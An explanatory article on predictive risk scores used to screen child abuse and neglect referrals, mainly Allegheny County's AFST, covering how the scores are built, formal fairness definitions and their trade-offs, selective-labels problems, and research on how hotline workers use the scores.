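# How child welfare workers see fairness and bias in family screening scores

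## What is a family screening score, and who uses it?

A family screening score is a number, usually from 1 to 20, that ranks a family reported for suspected child abuse or neglect by the predicted chance of a later event. The event is most often placement, the court-ordered removal of a child from home into foster care. A computer calculates the score from government records, and child welfare workers look at it when deciding whether to investigate the report.

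American child welfare agencies receive reports about more than seven million children a year, according to *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026). Each report is called a referral and may name several children. Staff either screen a referral in, which sends it for investigation, or screen it out, which closes it. Nationally, they screen in a little over half of referrals.

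Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the first such score at an American child abuse hotline in August 2016. Its tool is called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). Most of the research on what workers think of these scores comes from Allegheny and from Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers tried out a similar tool.

### One report, from the call to the investigation

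Suppose a teacher in Pittsburgh phones the hotline to say that two siblings keep coming to school hungry and unwashed. State staff first sort the report by its allegation, as Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) describe in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. (The county hired Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan to build the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, or AFST, which is relevant when their findings favor it.) If the allegation meets Pennsylvania's legal definition of abuse, the report becomes a Child Protective Services referral, and the county must investigate it regardless of any score. Other reports, mostly of neglect, become General Protective Services referrals, and the county may choose whether to investigate them.

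The siblings' referral, like most, is a General Protective Services referral. These made up 11,751 of the 15,768 referrals the county received in 2017, according to *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (DHS). The computer also produces a score for abuse referrals, but that score is not used to screen them.

The teacher's call goes to a call screener, the hotline caseworker who takes the report. The screener notes the allegations, checks the details against official records and adds anyone else who lives in the household. The screener then searches the county's Data Warehouse, which links records on past child welfare contact, jail, courts, behavioral health and other public services. A family's history with these systems is called its system involvement. The records include hundreds of data elements, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*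 (2020) explains that workers could hardly use them systematically for every call. A typical referral takes 30 to 60 minutes to process. In April 2019 the county had 23 call screener positions, with as few as four people working on a weekend evening.

After reviewing the call and the records, the screener runs the AFST with one click and gets a result for the whole referral. The screener then sends a recommendation to a supervisor, who makes the final decision. County rules require staff to generate the score before that decision.

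If the supervisor screens the referral in, an investigator from a regional office takes over. The investigator visits the home, talks to teachers and relatives, may collect medical information, and has to finish within 60 days. Investigators never see the score. They and their own supervisors can open a case, which may lead to monitoring, services or, in the most extreme cases, a court order removing a child. Staff screened in 44 percent of the General Protective Services referrals from 2010 to 2019 that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied. About 9 percent of the screened-in referrals led to a removal within three months.

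Before 2016, call screeners had the same records but little guidance on how to weigh them, and they told Rittenhouse and colleagues that they looked mainly at the child's age and the allegation. They almost never learned how a family fared after their decision unless a child died or nearly died. The county bases its case for the score on what its analysts found when they applied the model to those older decisions. Staff had screened out 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, an earlier version of the county's web page on the tool. "Risk" here means the model's own ranking, so the comparison relies on the model it is meant to justify. But the ranking did track later events. Among children whom staff screened in, about half of those in the highest-scoring group entered foster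 care within two years, compared with one percent in the lowest.

### What a wrong decision costs

Screening out the siblings' referral may leave them in a home where they are later hurt or not fed properly, but screening it in may put a family through an investigation when it needed no intervention or only needed food. Neglect is hard to tell from poverty over the phone. StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* cites a United Nations report that more than three quarters of American children taken into foster care enter it on neglect allegations, many of which stem from unstable housing, lack of food or lack of medical care.

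The county says it wants fewer errors of both kinds and more consistency between screeners. Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017) includes a pre-launch review of the plan by Tim Dare, a philosopher, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies. They accepted that any cut-off will label some safe families high risk and some endangered children low risk, and that the high-risk label carries a stigma. But they argued that the score should be compared with the alternatives, because workers made mistakes before it existed and would keep making them without it. They also thought that an inflated score does less damage here than in policing, because it leads to a home visit and an offer of help.

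Since 2023, Allegheny County has offered families in-home support, transportation and basic goods while an investigation is still open. Before then, families could get most services only after staff opened a case. Allegheny County DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025) reports that 1,759 families received this help in 2024–25 and that 78 percent of them avoided a case. The plan gives no comparison group, so it does not show how many would have avoided one without the help.

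These burdens fall unevenly by race. About 13.5 percent of Allegheny County's residents are Black, but about half of its referrals involve a Black child, an imbalance that exists before anyone runs a score. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a referral as involving a Black child if it names at least one, even when other children on it are white.

### How the county makes the score

The AFST makes a separate prediction for every child in the household, including those the caller did not name as victims. Each prediction draws on records about the child, siblings, parents, other household members and the alleged perpetrator. A father's jail booking or a mother's own contact with child welfare can therefore affect a child's score.

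Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describe how they built the tool's second version. From referrals made between April 2010 and July 2014, they kept the 45,801 child records in which staff had screened the child in, since only those showed what followed an investigation. Each record had 451 candidate predictors. The team fitted the model on 70 percent of the records and tested it on the other 30 percent, keeping all children on the same referral in the same group. To predict removal from home within two years, they used LASSO, a form of regression that drops predictors which add little and weights the rest. It kept 126 predictors.

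The team then divided the predictions into twenty equal bands. A child with a score of 20 is in the top five percent by predicted chance of removal, a child with a 19 is in the next five percent, and so on. The score is a rank, so a 20 does not mean that removal is certain, or that it is twice as likely as at a score of 10.

One measure of the score's accuracy is how often a child who later entered foster care had a higher score than a child who did not. This was true for about 76 percent of randomly chosen pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. The figure was 74 percent among Black children and 77 percent among other children. Whether a difference like this makes the tool unfair depends on which formal definition of fairness is used.

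Call screeners see one result, based on the highest-scoring child, rather than the separate predictions. If one sibling scores 12 and the other 16, the screen shows 16. The scale is designed so that 15 percent of child records score 18 or above, but 24 percent of referrals met the rule for high-risk treatment, which begins at 18. This is presumably in part because a family with several children has several chances of a high score. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that referrals involving Black children tend to name more children, and more young ones. Using the highest child's score can therefore raise scores for Black families somewhat more often, even though the model does not include race.

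The county left race out of the score's inputs because including it did not make the predictions more accurate. It concedes that other predictors, such as criminal justice history, correlate with race and may carry institutional bias into the score. Call screeners can still often tell a child's race from the caller's description or the records.

The county does not score a family if the Data Warehouse has nothing beyond age, sex and address on anyone in the referral. Staff then decide without the tool, as they did before 2016.

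### Versions and protocols

The first version ran from August 2016 until late 2018 and used two models. One predicted placement within two years for a child whom staff screened in. The other predicted re-referral, a new report about the same child, within two years of being screened out. Staff saw the highest score that either model gave for any child. In an example from Vaithianathan and colleagues, the older of two siblings scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, and the younger scores 7 and 11, so staff would see 15. With the placement model alone, the family's score would be 12.

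The score has worked this way since late 2018, when the second version dropped the re-referral model. Vaithianathan and colleagues give several reasons for the change. A high re-referral score could reflect a custody dispute in which one parent keeps phoning the hotline. Referral is also the step with the largest racial disparity, so a model that predicts re-referral tends to overrepresent Black children. Screening staff had found that calls with high re-referral scores often did not seem to warrant investigation, and hospital injury records showed that the model added nothing to the placement model. Workers' objections to predicting placement are a separate matter.

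The county also changed the model's inputs. It dropped public-assistance records, such as food and cash benefits, because its data no longer matched the data used to build the first version. It dropped most of the behavioral health fields for a similar reason. It added birth records, and it also added the allegations themselves, which call screeners had always relied on heavily but the first version had not used. The county introduced another update in July 2019, and that version was still the latest when Rittenhouse and colleagues wrote in 2026.

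A score can also set a default decision. Under the high-risk protocol, if the score is high enough and the child is young enough, the default is to screen in the referral. A supervisor who departs from that default, which is called an override, must record a reason. The low-risk protocol recommends screening out, but staff need no special approval to investigate. When either protocol applies, the screener sees a notice instead of the score. For all other referrals, which made up 72 percent of the total in the 2019 figures, the screener sees the score on a bar running from green to red, and no decision is set as the default or recommended.

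The cut-offs have moved over time. The last row of the table follows an April 2024 summary of research by Allegheny County DHS.

| Period | Screen-in is the default | Screen-out is the default |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to late 2018 | Score of 18 or more, then labeled "mandatory" though supervisors could override it | No such rule |
| From late 2018 | Score of 18 or more, with a child aged 16 or under (24% of referrals) | Score below 11, with every child 12 or older (4% of referrals) |
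| As of April 2024 | Score of 18 or more, with a child under 16 | Score of 12 or less, with every child 7 or older |

Published accounts differ by a point or a year on some of these limits. The larger change came in October 2019, when the county widened the rule for low scores to include families with much younger children. So a study of how workers treat "the score" may be about a number, a default or both, depending on its date and which referrals it covers.

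### The Douglas County Decision Aide

The Colorado tool is closely related to the AFST and was built with the same research center at Auckland University of Technology. Eiermann and colleagues describe it as a LASSO model that uses 460 predictors to score a child's risk of removal within 24 months on a scale of 1 to 20. The developers trained it on child welfare and public-benefit records from the Denver area, excluding Douglas County itself. Unlike the AFST, it uses no data on parents' criminal records.

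The screen is also plainer, showing the score on a dial next to a chart of how often children at each score enter foster care. The chance was under 5 percent for scores below 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20. A worker in Douglas County can see from this that most children with the top score stay at home.

The people who read the score also work differently in the two counties. In Douglas County, a group of caseworkers called a RED team (for read, evaluate and direct) meets to review and discuss each incoming referral. The county randomly assigned teams to see the score or not, and videotaped the meetings. Eiermann and colleagues used the usable recordings, from 41 meetings covering 207 referrals, to study what caseworkers said to one another when they could see the score. In Allegheny, researchers have mostly had to rely on interviews, observation and records of decisions.

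Counties that use the highest-child rule display the scores differently. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment with a similar tool in a county where workers see each child's score, with the highest emphasized. In Allegheny, screeners cannot tell from the result which child's score it is.

### Where agencies use such scores now

Allegheny County DHS's current page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as part of everyday screening and adds that the department has advised other jurisdictions on building their own. Brodsky (2026), in *Recognize*, a policy report that argues for wider adoption, lists the places using predictive models as of June 2026: Allegheny and Northampton counties in Pennsylvania; Arapahoe, Douglas and Larimer counties in Colorado; Los Angeles County; and the state of Idaho. Officials in Idaho, the newest adopter, told StateScoop in December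 2025 that they planned a pilot in January and a statewide launch in March. Brodsky describes a statewide model there that supports both report intake and the supervision of investigations.

Los Angeles County also uses a score, but its hotline workers do not use it to screen referrals. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the county scores a referral only after the hotline has accepted it for investigation. Referrals that score in the top tenth and involve a child aged 10 or younger get closer supervision during the investigation. The county began this supervision in three offices in 2021, expanded it through 2025 and 2026, and added the last regional office in June 2026. Since July 2025, three regional offices have also used low scores, together with other conditions such as no allegation of physical or sexual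 abuse, to identify referrals that staff might close after all. Over five months, that rule flagged 378 of 2,005 investigations for a second look.

Oregon dropped its tool, an algorithm inspired by Allegheny's that it had used since 2018. In May 2022 the state told staff that it would stop using the tool by the end of June, according to Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services Ends Its Use of Child Abuse Risk Algorithm* (2022). The announcement came weeks after an Associated Press investigation into racial disparities in Allegheny's scores. PBS's *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* identifies the replacement as Structured Decision Making, a checklist-style assessment that many other agencies use. StateScoop's December 2025 article still lists Oregon as a user, but it mentions no relaunch, and the 2022 reports give a specific end date. California's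 state government dropped its plans for a predictive tool before using one, partly over worries about racial equity, but that decision did not bind Los Angeles, which runs its own model.

It is hard to give a firm national count of agencies that use hotline scores. A 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey, cited in WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, found that child welfare agencies in at least 26 states and Washington, D.C., had considered algorithmic tools and that agencies in at least 11 states had deployed them, but those counts include other tools besides hotline scores. Most agencies still assess risk with forms that workers fill in by hand, as the federal Administration for Children and Families (ACF) acknowledges in *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026). The brief encourages states to move to predictive models and lists hotline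 screening first among the uses. In June 2026, the federal health department offered state agencies $6 million to pilot predictive analytics, according to Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026).

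## What would make such a score fair, in formal terms?

A formal definition of fairness turns a general idea, such as treating Black and white families equally, into something an analyst can calculate. Researchers have proposed dozens of these definitions, as Cheng, Bullock and colleagues (2021) note in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems*. Six matter most for hotline screening. Some of these six conflict, so a county that uses a family screening score favors some definitions over others, whether or not it means to.

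In the formulas below, S is the score, and c is the cut-off at which a family counts as high risk, or "flagged" (18 under the AFST's high-risk protocol). Y is 1 if the predicted event happens and 0 if it does not. For the AFST, the event is placement within two years. P(Y = 1 | S = 20, Black) is the share of Black children with a score of 20 who later enter foster care.

### Definitions that need no outcome data

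The simplest definition is to leave race out of the inputs:

S = f(X), where the records X do not include race

Under one formal definition, a score is fair if it doesn't use race, so two families with otherwise identical records get the same score. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) meets this definition, but other records can still serve as proxies for race.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) show how this happens in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, which an economics journal published in 2025. For a score that adds up weighted inputs, they write the racial difference in scores between people with the same true outcome as

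Δ = Γ₁β₁ + Γ₂β₂ + … 

Here β is the weight on an input, and Γ is how much higher that input tends to be for Black people than for white people with the same true outcome. If police have jailed Black fathers more often than white fathers whose children are equally safe, then Γ is positive for jail bookings, and any positive weight on bookings raises Black families' scores. The AFST turns its predictions into ranks, so the algebra describes it only approximately, but bookings can raise its scores in the same way. Dobbie, Arnold and Hull (2021) found in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* that two algorithms discriminated against Black defendants in New York City bail decisions, even though neither had race in its training data.

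Statistical parity looks only at who gets flagged:

P(S ≥ c | Black) = P(S ≥ c | white)

Under one formal definition, a score is fair if it flags the same share of families in each group. Analysts can check this on the day the score goes live, because it does not depend on what happens to the families afterwards. For the same reason, it does not show whether the score flags the right families. An agency could meet this definition by flagging the riskiest families in one group and the same share of families at random in the other.

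A gap in flagging rates can also be hard to interpret. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a national child welfare model in an unnamed Latin American country. The model rated children with national citizenship as high risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children. The auditors suspected that it was missing migrant children, many of whom lack a national identification number and so probably leave fewer records. They did not conclude that the model was too harsh on citizens.

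Another definition drops groups altogether and asks that similar families get similar scores. One way to write it is

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

The gap between two families' scores should be no larger than d, the distance between the families. Choosing d is the hard part. Cheng and colleagues built a screen on which people set their own weight for each fact about a family, and the computer calculated a distance from the weighted differences. Someone who gives a father's old jail record no weight will see two families that differ only in that record as identical, and will object if their scores differ. Someone who gives it a lot of weight will not object, and there is no way to tell from the data which of them is right.

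### Definitions that depend on what happens later

Calibration within groups requires a score to mean the same thing for each group:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, Black) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, white), for every score s

If 15 percent of Black children with a score of 14 later enter foster care, so should 15 percent of white children with a 14. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain why this matters to whoever reads the score. If it fails, the reader has a reason to treat two families with the same number differently because of their race. (Their own version is stricter. It treats the score as a probability, and the share of people with the outcome has to match it. The AFST's score is a rank, so only the comparison between groups applies.)

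Predictive parity is closely related to calibration but applies only to flagged families. It means that the share of flagged families that go on to have the outcome is equal across groups. This share is called the score's precision, or positive predictive value (PPV).

Calibration alone is a weak protection. A score could give every Black family the average risk for Black families, give each white family its own detailed prediction, and still be perfectly calibrated for both groups. But it would flag either all the Black families or none of them.

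Equal error rates, which computer scientists call equalized odds, require two equations:

P(S ≥ c | Y = 0, Black) = P(S ≥ c | Y = 0, white)

P(S < c | Y = 1, Black) = P(S < c | Y = 1, white)

The first compares false positive rates (FPR), the share of families flagged among those with no later placement. The second compares false negative rates, the share of families missed among those with a later placement. A false negative rate of 40 percent is the same as a true positive rate (TPR) of 60 percent.

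The last definition, unwarranted disparity, is usually applied to what workers decide rather than to the score. In *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) define it as a racial difference in decisions about children who have the same potential for future maltreatment. Let D be 1 if staff screen the referral in, and let M be 1 if the child would be maltreated if left at home. Then

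Δ₀ = P(D = 1 | M = 0, Black) − P(D = 1 | M = 0, white)

Δ₁ = P(D = 1 | M = 1, Black) − P(D = 1 | M = 1, white)

Overall unwarranted disparity = (1 − μ)Δ₀ + μΔ₁

where μ is the share of all referred children with M = 1. Suppose that share is 20 percent. If staff screen in Black children 5 points more often among those who would be safe and 10 points more often among those who would not, the overall figure is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10, or 6 points. Because it is an average, gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, so Baron and colleagues also report Δ₀ and Δ₁ separately.

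One way to measure fairness is to compare Black and white children with the same potential for maltreatment. The common practice is to compare families with similar incomes, allegations and histories, but if discrimination works partly through one of those factors, adjusting for it hides some of the discrimination. Comparing by potential avoids this problem. Nobody can observe that potential directly, so Baron and colleagues use a new maltreatment investigation within six months as a stand-in. They found unwarranted disparities at Michigan's hotline, and Rittenhouse and colleagues have since applied the measure to Allegheny County.

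### Why one score cannot meet them all

The conflict between these definitions became widely known through a dispute about criminal courts. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, was biased because Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017) showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that both findings were correct, and that equal reliability made some imbalance in error rates unavoidable because the two groups reoffended at different rates. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, those rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

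The argument depends on the base rate p, which is the share of a group that has the outcome. Take a group of N families. Of these, pN have the outcome, and the score correctly flags TPR × pN of them. If the precision is PPV, then each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the false flags by the (1 − p)N families without the outcome gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

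If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

Suppose a county scores 1,000 families in each of two groups. In Group A, 20 percent of families would have a child placed in foster care, compared with 10 percent in Group B. The score has 40 percent precision and a 60 percent true positive rate in both groups.

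| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Families | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Families with a later placement | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of those) | 120 | 60 |
| All flagged families (40% of them correctly) | 300 | 150 |
| Wrongly flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Families with no later placement | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 22.5% | 10% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the score misses the same share of placements in each. But among families that would never have had a child placed, those in Group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in Group B. Statistical parity fails too, since the score flags 30 percent of Group A and 15 percent of Group B.

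The county could close any one of these gaps, but each fix would make another measure worse. If it lowered Group A's false positive rate to 10 percent and kept precision at 40 percent, it would flag far fewer families and catch only 27 percent of the placements in that group, instead of 60 percent. If it instead raised Group B's false positive rate to 22.5 percent and still caught 60 of that group's 100 placements, only about 23 percent of Group B's flags would be correct. If it flagged 150 families in each group to achieve statistical parity, with precision still at 40 percent, it would catch 30 percent of placements in Group A and 60 percent in Group B.

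Kleinberg and colleagues proved a more general result that does not depend on a cut-off. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups for people who have the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Leaving race out of the score does not remove the conflict, because the proof also covers scores that do not use race. The result also applies to human judgment, so a county that dropped its score would face the same conflict in its workers' risk ratings.

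Which definition to give up depends partly on what a flag does to a family, so the mathematics alone can't settle it. Chouldechova's analysis of harm covers cases where a high-risk rating brings a stricter penalty, which makes false positives the main concern, but she notes that in other settings a high rating brings help. An investigation can bring both. People who see it mainly as an intrusion will care most about the 22.5 percent, while those who see it mainly as protection will care most about the children the score misses.

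### The developers' 2018 audit

*A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) reports an early fairness audit of the AFST by its own developers. The team tested a close copy of the AFST's first placement model and a possible replacement, a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They used 14,417 records of screened-in children that they had not used to build either model. The county later chose a LASSO model instead, so the results describe neither the second version of the AFST nor the one in use today.

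The team tested a copy because its original accuracy figures for the AFST were too high. The earlier test had split some siblings from the same referral between the training data and the test data, and siblings often have the same outcome. The team had also chosen the model's predictors using all the records, including those meant for testing. After the team corrected both mistakes, when a child who was later placed was paired with one who was not, the placed child had the higher score 74 percent of the time. Flagging the top quarter of scores identified 54 percent of the children who were later placed and wrongly flagged 20 percent of the others.

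The audit checked calibration, overall accuracy and error rates by race. Calibration failed at the top of the scale. Among children with a score of 20, half of the Black children later entered foster care, compared with 30 percent of the white children. A white child with a 20 had about the same chance of placement as a Black child with an 18. The copied model was also poorly calibrated for scores from 1 to 5. The random forest did better at the low end but still had problems at the top.

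By this definition, the top scores overstated the risk to white children relative to Black children, the opposite of what many critics of such tools would expect. But calibration uses placement as the measure of true risk. If investigators and courts remove Black children more readily than white children in similar danger, that would produce the same pattern.

Accuracy across all cut-offs was similar for most racial groups, but at the top-quarter cut-off the false positive rate was significantly higher for mixed-race children. The developers warned that mixed-race families might come to seem over-investigated compared with white families. They also cautioned that some of these "false positives" could be justified investigations, because placement is only one reason to investigate a report. They repeated the analysis by sex and by poverty status and found no strong sign of bias.

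The developers discussed correcting the scores separately for each racial group. That would improve calibration, but it would mean using race to calculate the score. The county's ethics reviewers had been open to using race as a predictor if it substantively improved the predictions.

Chouldechova and colleagues also propose what they call an oracle test, which involves imagining an oracle that knows for certain which children will be placed. Its predictions would be calibrated and would have no errors in any group, so any remaining objection would be about something other than accuracy. One might still object, for example, that placement is the wrong thing to predict, or that knowing a child will be placed does not show what help would prevent it. The researchers add that a fair model does not guarantee fair screening, because workers are free to ignore the score.

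### Outcomes that nobody sees

The audit could test the score only on children whose referrals staff had screened in. The county had 76,964 records from April 2010 to July 2014, and staff had screened in 46,503 of them. For most of the rest, nobody knows whether an investigation would have led to placement. But the score is supposed to help staff decide whether to investigate, so it has to work for those children too. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

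Some indirect evidence came from children whom staff screened out but who were soon reported again and screened in. The models still seemed to perform well for them. The developers called this evidence preliminary, and children who are quickly reported again may not resemble those who never are.

Screening decisions can also change the outcome that the score predicts, because an investigation may bring a family food, child care or treatment that prevents it. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) illustrate the problem in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* with students who pass an exam because they had a tutor. For a similar example with a hotline, suppose that 100 of 200 Black families and 100 of 200 white families would be reported again if nobody investigated, and that an investigation always prevents the new report. A perfect score flags exactly those 100 families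 in each group, but staff investigate 60 of the flagged Black families and only 30 of the flagged white ones.

An analyst who later checks the records will find 160 Black families with no new report. The score flagged 60 of them, an apparent false positive rate of 37.5 percent. Among white families with no new report, it flagged 30 out of 130, or 23 percent. The score classified every family correctly, so the whole gap comes from whom staff chose to investigate.

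Researchers can estimate missing outcomes when cases are assigned almost at random. Michigan's hotline sends each call to the available screener who has waited longest, so each screener gets a nearly random mix of the calls in any given shift. Baron and colleagues imagine a "supremely negligent" screener whose calls almost never lead to foster care. Nearly all of those children would stay at home, so their rate of maltreatment would approximate the average risk for all referred children. No such screener exists, so the researchers extrapolate from screeners whose calls rarely lead to placement.

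They also calculate bounds that need no extrapolation, by assuming first that every child in foster care would have been safe at home and then that none would have been. Because only about 3.5 percent of Michigan's investigations end in placement, the two bounds are fairly close. Chouldechova and colleagues doubted that methods based on random assignment would carry over easily to Allegheny County, where screeners and supervisors sit together and influence one another's decisions.

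### Estimating the risk of doing nothing

Coston and colleagues take another approach, which they tried on Allegheny data. They argue that a hotline score should predict what would happen if staff screened the referral out, because that is the risk a worker needs to weigh. They write Y₀ for the outcome without an investigation and Y₁ for the outcome with one, and the county sees only one of the two for any family.

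They compared two models. The standard model learned from all past referrals, whatever staff had decided, so it tended to underestimate the danger to families that investigations had helped. The counterfactual model learned to predict Y₀ from screened-out referrals only. Its outcome was re-referral within six months, because placement is rarely observed after a screen-out.

To test the models on all families, the researchers estimated Y₀ even for those whom staff had investigated:

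estimate = s₀(X) + [(1 − T)/(1 − π(X))] × (Y − s₀(X))

Here s₀(X) is the counterfactual model's prediction, T is 1 if staff screened the referral in, and π(X) is the estimated chance that they would. For a screened-in referral, the second term is zero, so the estimate is the prediction. For a screened-out referral, the second term corrects for the prediction's error, and the correction gets more weight if staff rarely screen out similar referrals. Suppose the model gives a family a 30 percent risk, and staff screen it out when the chance of their doing so was 25 percent. If someone then reports the family again, the estimate is 0.3 + 4 × 0.7, or 3.1. This can't be one family's probability, but the correction represents four similar families, and the average over many families is sensible. The method is called doubly robust because it works if either the model of outcomes or the model of staff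 decisions is right.

It also assumes that investigating one family does not affect another family's outcome, and that every referral had some chance of being screened out. The most demanding assumption is that the data include everything that affected both the staff's decision and the family's outcome. Coston and colleagues think this is reasonable for Allegheny, since each call came with more than 1,000 recorded features, including the screener's own risk and danger ratings. But they acknowledge that nobody can test it. For example, a screener may have heard panic in a caller's voice that was never recorded.

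The usual test and the new one gave opposite results on more than 30,000 Allegheny calls. The standard model looked better when both models were judged against what was later recorded, and the counterfactual model looked poorly calibrated by race. Coston and colleagues attribute the racial pattern to Black families being more likely to be investigated, which lowered their re-referrals. The counterfactual model was well calibrated for both Black and white families when judged by the doubly robust estimates, while the standard model underestimated the risk to both.

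No one knows the true Y₀ for investigated families, so the researchers looked for other evidence. They checked which referrals each model would have screened in at a rate of 50 percent, about the actual rate at the time. The counterfactual model would have flagged 73 percent of the cases that ended in placement, and the standard model slightly more than half. This supports the counterfactual model, but the comparison assumes that workers were good at spotting danger, a skill the county introduced a score to improve. Re-referral is also a doubtful measure of harm, and the county dropped its own re-referral model in 2018.

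Equalizing a score's recorded error rates can leave an under-served group worse off. Coston and colleagues proved that equal error rates in the recorded outcomes imply equal error rates for Y₀ only under conditions that are unlikely to hold in practice. They then tried a standard correction on 100,000 made-up cases in which one group got more help than the other at the same level of risk. The correction made the recorded error rates equal, but a measure of missed risk calculated with Y₀ rose from 0.50 for both groups to 0.58 for the group that had received more help and 0.64 for the group that had received less. The researchers did not repeat this test on the Allegheny data, where re-referral rates and error rates were already balanced by race.

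### Recent work on fairer scores

Later researchers have relaxed the assumption that the data record everything important. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) lets an analyst specify how much screened-in and screened-out families might differ in ways the data do not show. The method gives a range for the score's accuracy instead of a single figure. A county could use it to work out how much unrecorded information screeners would have to be getting from calls before a finding about its score no longer held.

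Counterfactual fairness can also mean that a family would have received the same score if it had been of another race. This definition involves a change in the family's race, while Coston and colleagues' involves a change in the screening decision. In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) explain that the available data often cannot show whether the score would have been the same, so they calculate upper and lower bounds and demonstrate them on COMPAS. Coston and colleagues consider the race-based definition a poor fit for child welfare. If discrimination has left a child in greater danger, scoring the child as though it had never happened could take away help that the child now needs.

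An unequal score can be unjustified even when definitions of fairness conflict, because it may be less accurate or less fair than it has to be. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) describes each possible scoring rule by its error in one group, its error in the other and its gap on a chosen fairness measure. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule improves one of these without worsening another. Any rule off the frontier can therefore be replaced by a better one without losing accuracy or fairness. This matters in American employment law, where a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer equally well.

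Missing outcomes make the frontier uncertain as well. Liu and colleagues therefore check whether any possible pattern of missing outcomes could put the current rule on the frontier. If none could, they construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This version of the method works for yes-or-no rules and measures fairness by statistical parity, which does not depend on outcomes. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) covers measures that do, for which the analyst has to fill in the missing outcomes with another model's predictions. Liu and colleagues are still preparing their first applications to real data, so nobody has yet used their test to show whether a county's hotline score could be fairer without becoming less accurate.

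Arnold and colleagues go further by building a replacement score. They estimate how much each input differs by race among people with the same true outcome, subtract that difference, and fit the score again. In the New York bail data, a conventional algorithm rated Black defendants' risk 2.5 percentage points higher than that of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The adjusted algorithm removed the gap. It was also more accurate, with 12 percent less squared error, because the researchers had corrected for the missing outcomes of defendants who stayed in jail.

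The adjustment has to use each person's race, so it gives up the simplest definition of fairness to meet another. Arnold and colleagues say its legal status is unclear. A conventional score may be open to challenge because it gives higher scores to Black people than to others who pose the same risk, and the corrected score because it treats people differently by race. Bias in an earlier decision can also affect the correction of a later one. In *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024) found that discrimination in call screening meaningfully affects algorithmic recommendations meant to remove unwarranted disparity in foster care placement.

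## What do frontline workers mean by a fair decision?

Workers who screen reports of abuse and neglect mostly consider a decision fair if it rests on the facts of the particular family and more than one person has checked it. They disagree about whether fairness means ignoring a family's race or taking it into account. These ideas overlap only partly with formal definitions of fairness, most of which compare rates between groups.

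Much of the evidence comes from two visits to one office, so it helps to know how the researchers collected it.

### The July 2021 visits to Allegheny's hotline

In July 2021, a team led from Carnegie Mellon University visited the Allegheny County hotline twice within two weeks. The team interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors, watched 11 of them at work, and published two papers. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) combines the interviews with the county's screening records to test whether workers widen or narrow the score's racial gap. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) examines when workers rely on the AFST. Both papers draw on the same 13 people, so neither paper's findings are independent confirmation of the other's.

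Kawakami and colleagues sat with workers during their shifts and asked them to think aloud as they reviewed referrals. They report about 37.5 hours of observation and interviews. Call screeners took 32 calls in that time, but only seven led to a recommendation using the score. The researchers also watched two supervisors make 14 decisions over a total of an hour and a half. The team's observations of how workers used the score therefore come from 21 occasions, and the rest of the evidence is what workers said about it.

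Most of the 13 knew the job well. All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners had held their positions for at least five years, and seven of the 13 had done the same work before the AFST existed. The nine screeners were a sizable share of the office, which had 23 screener positions in 2019.

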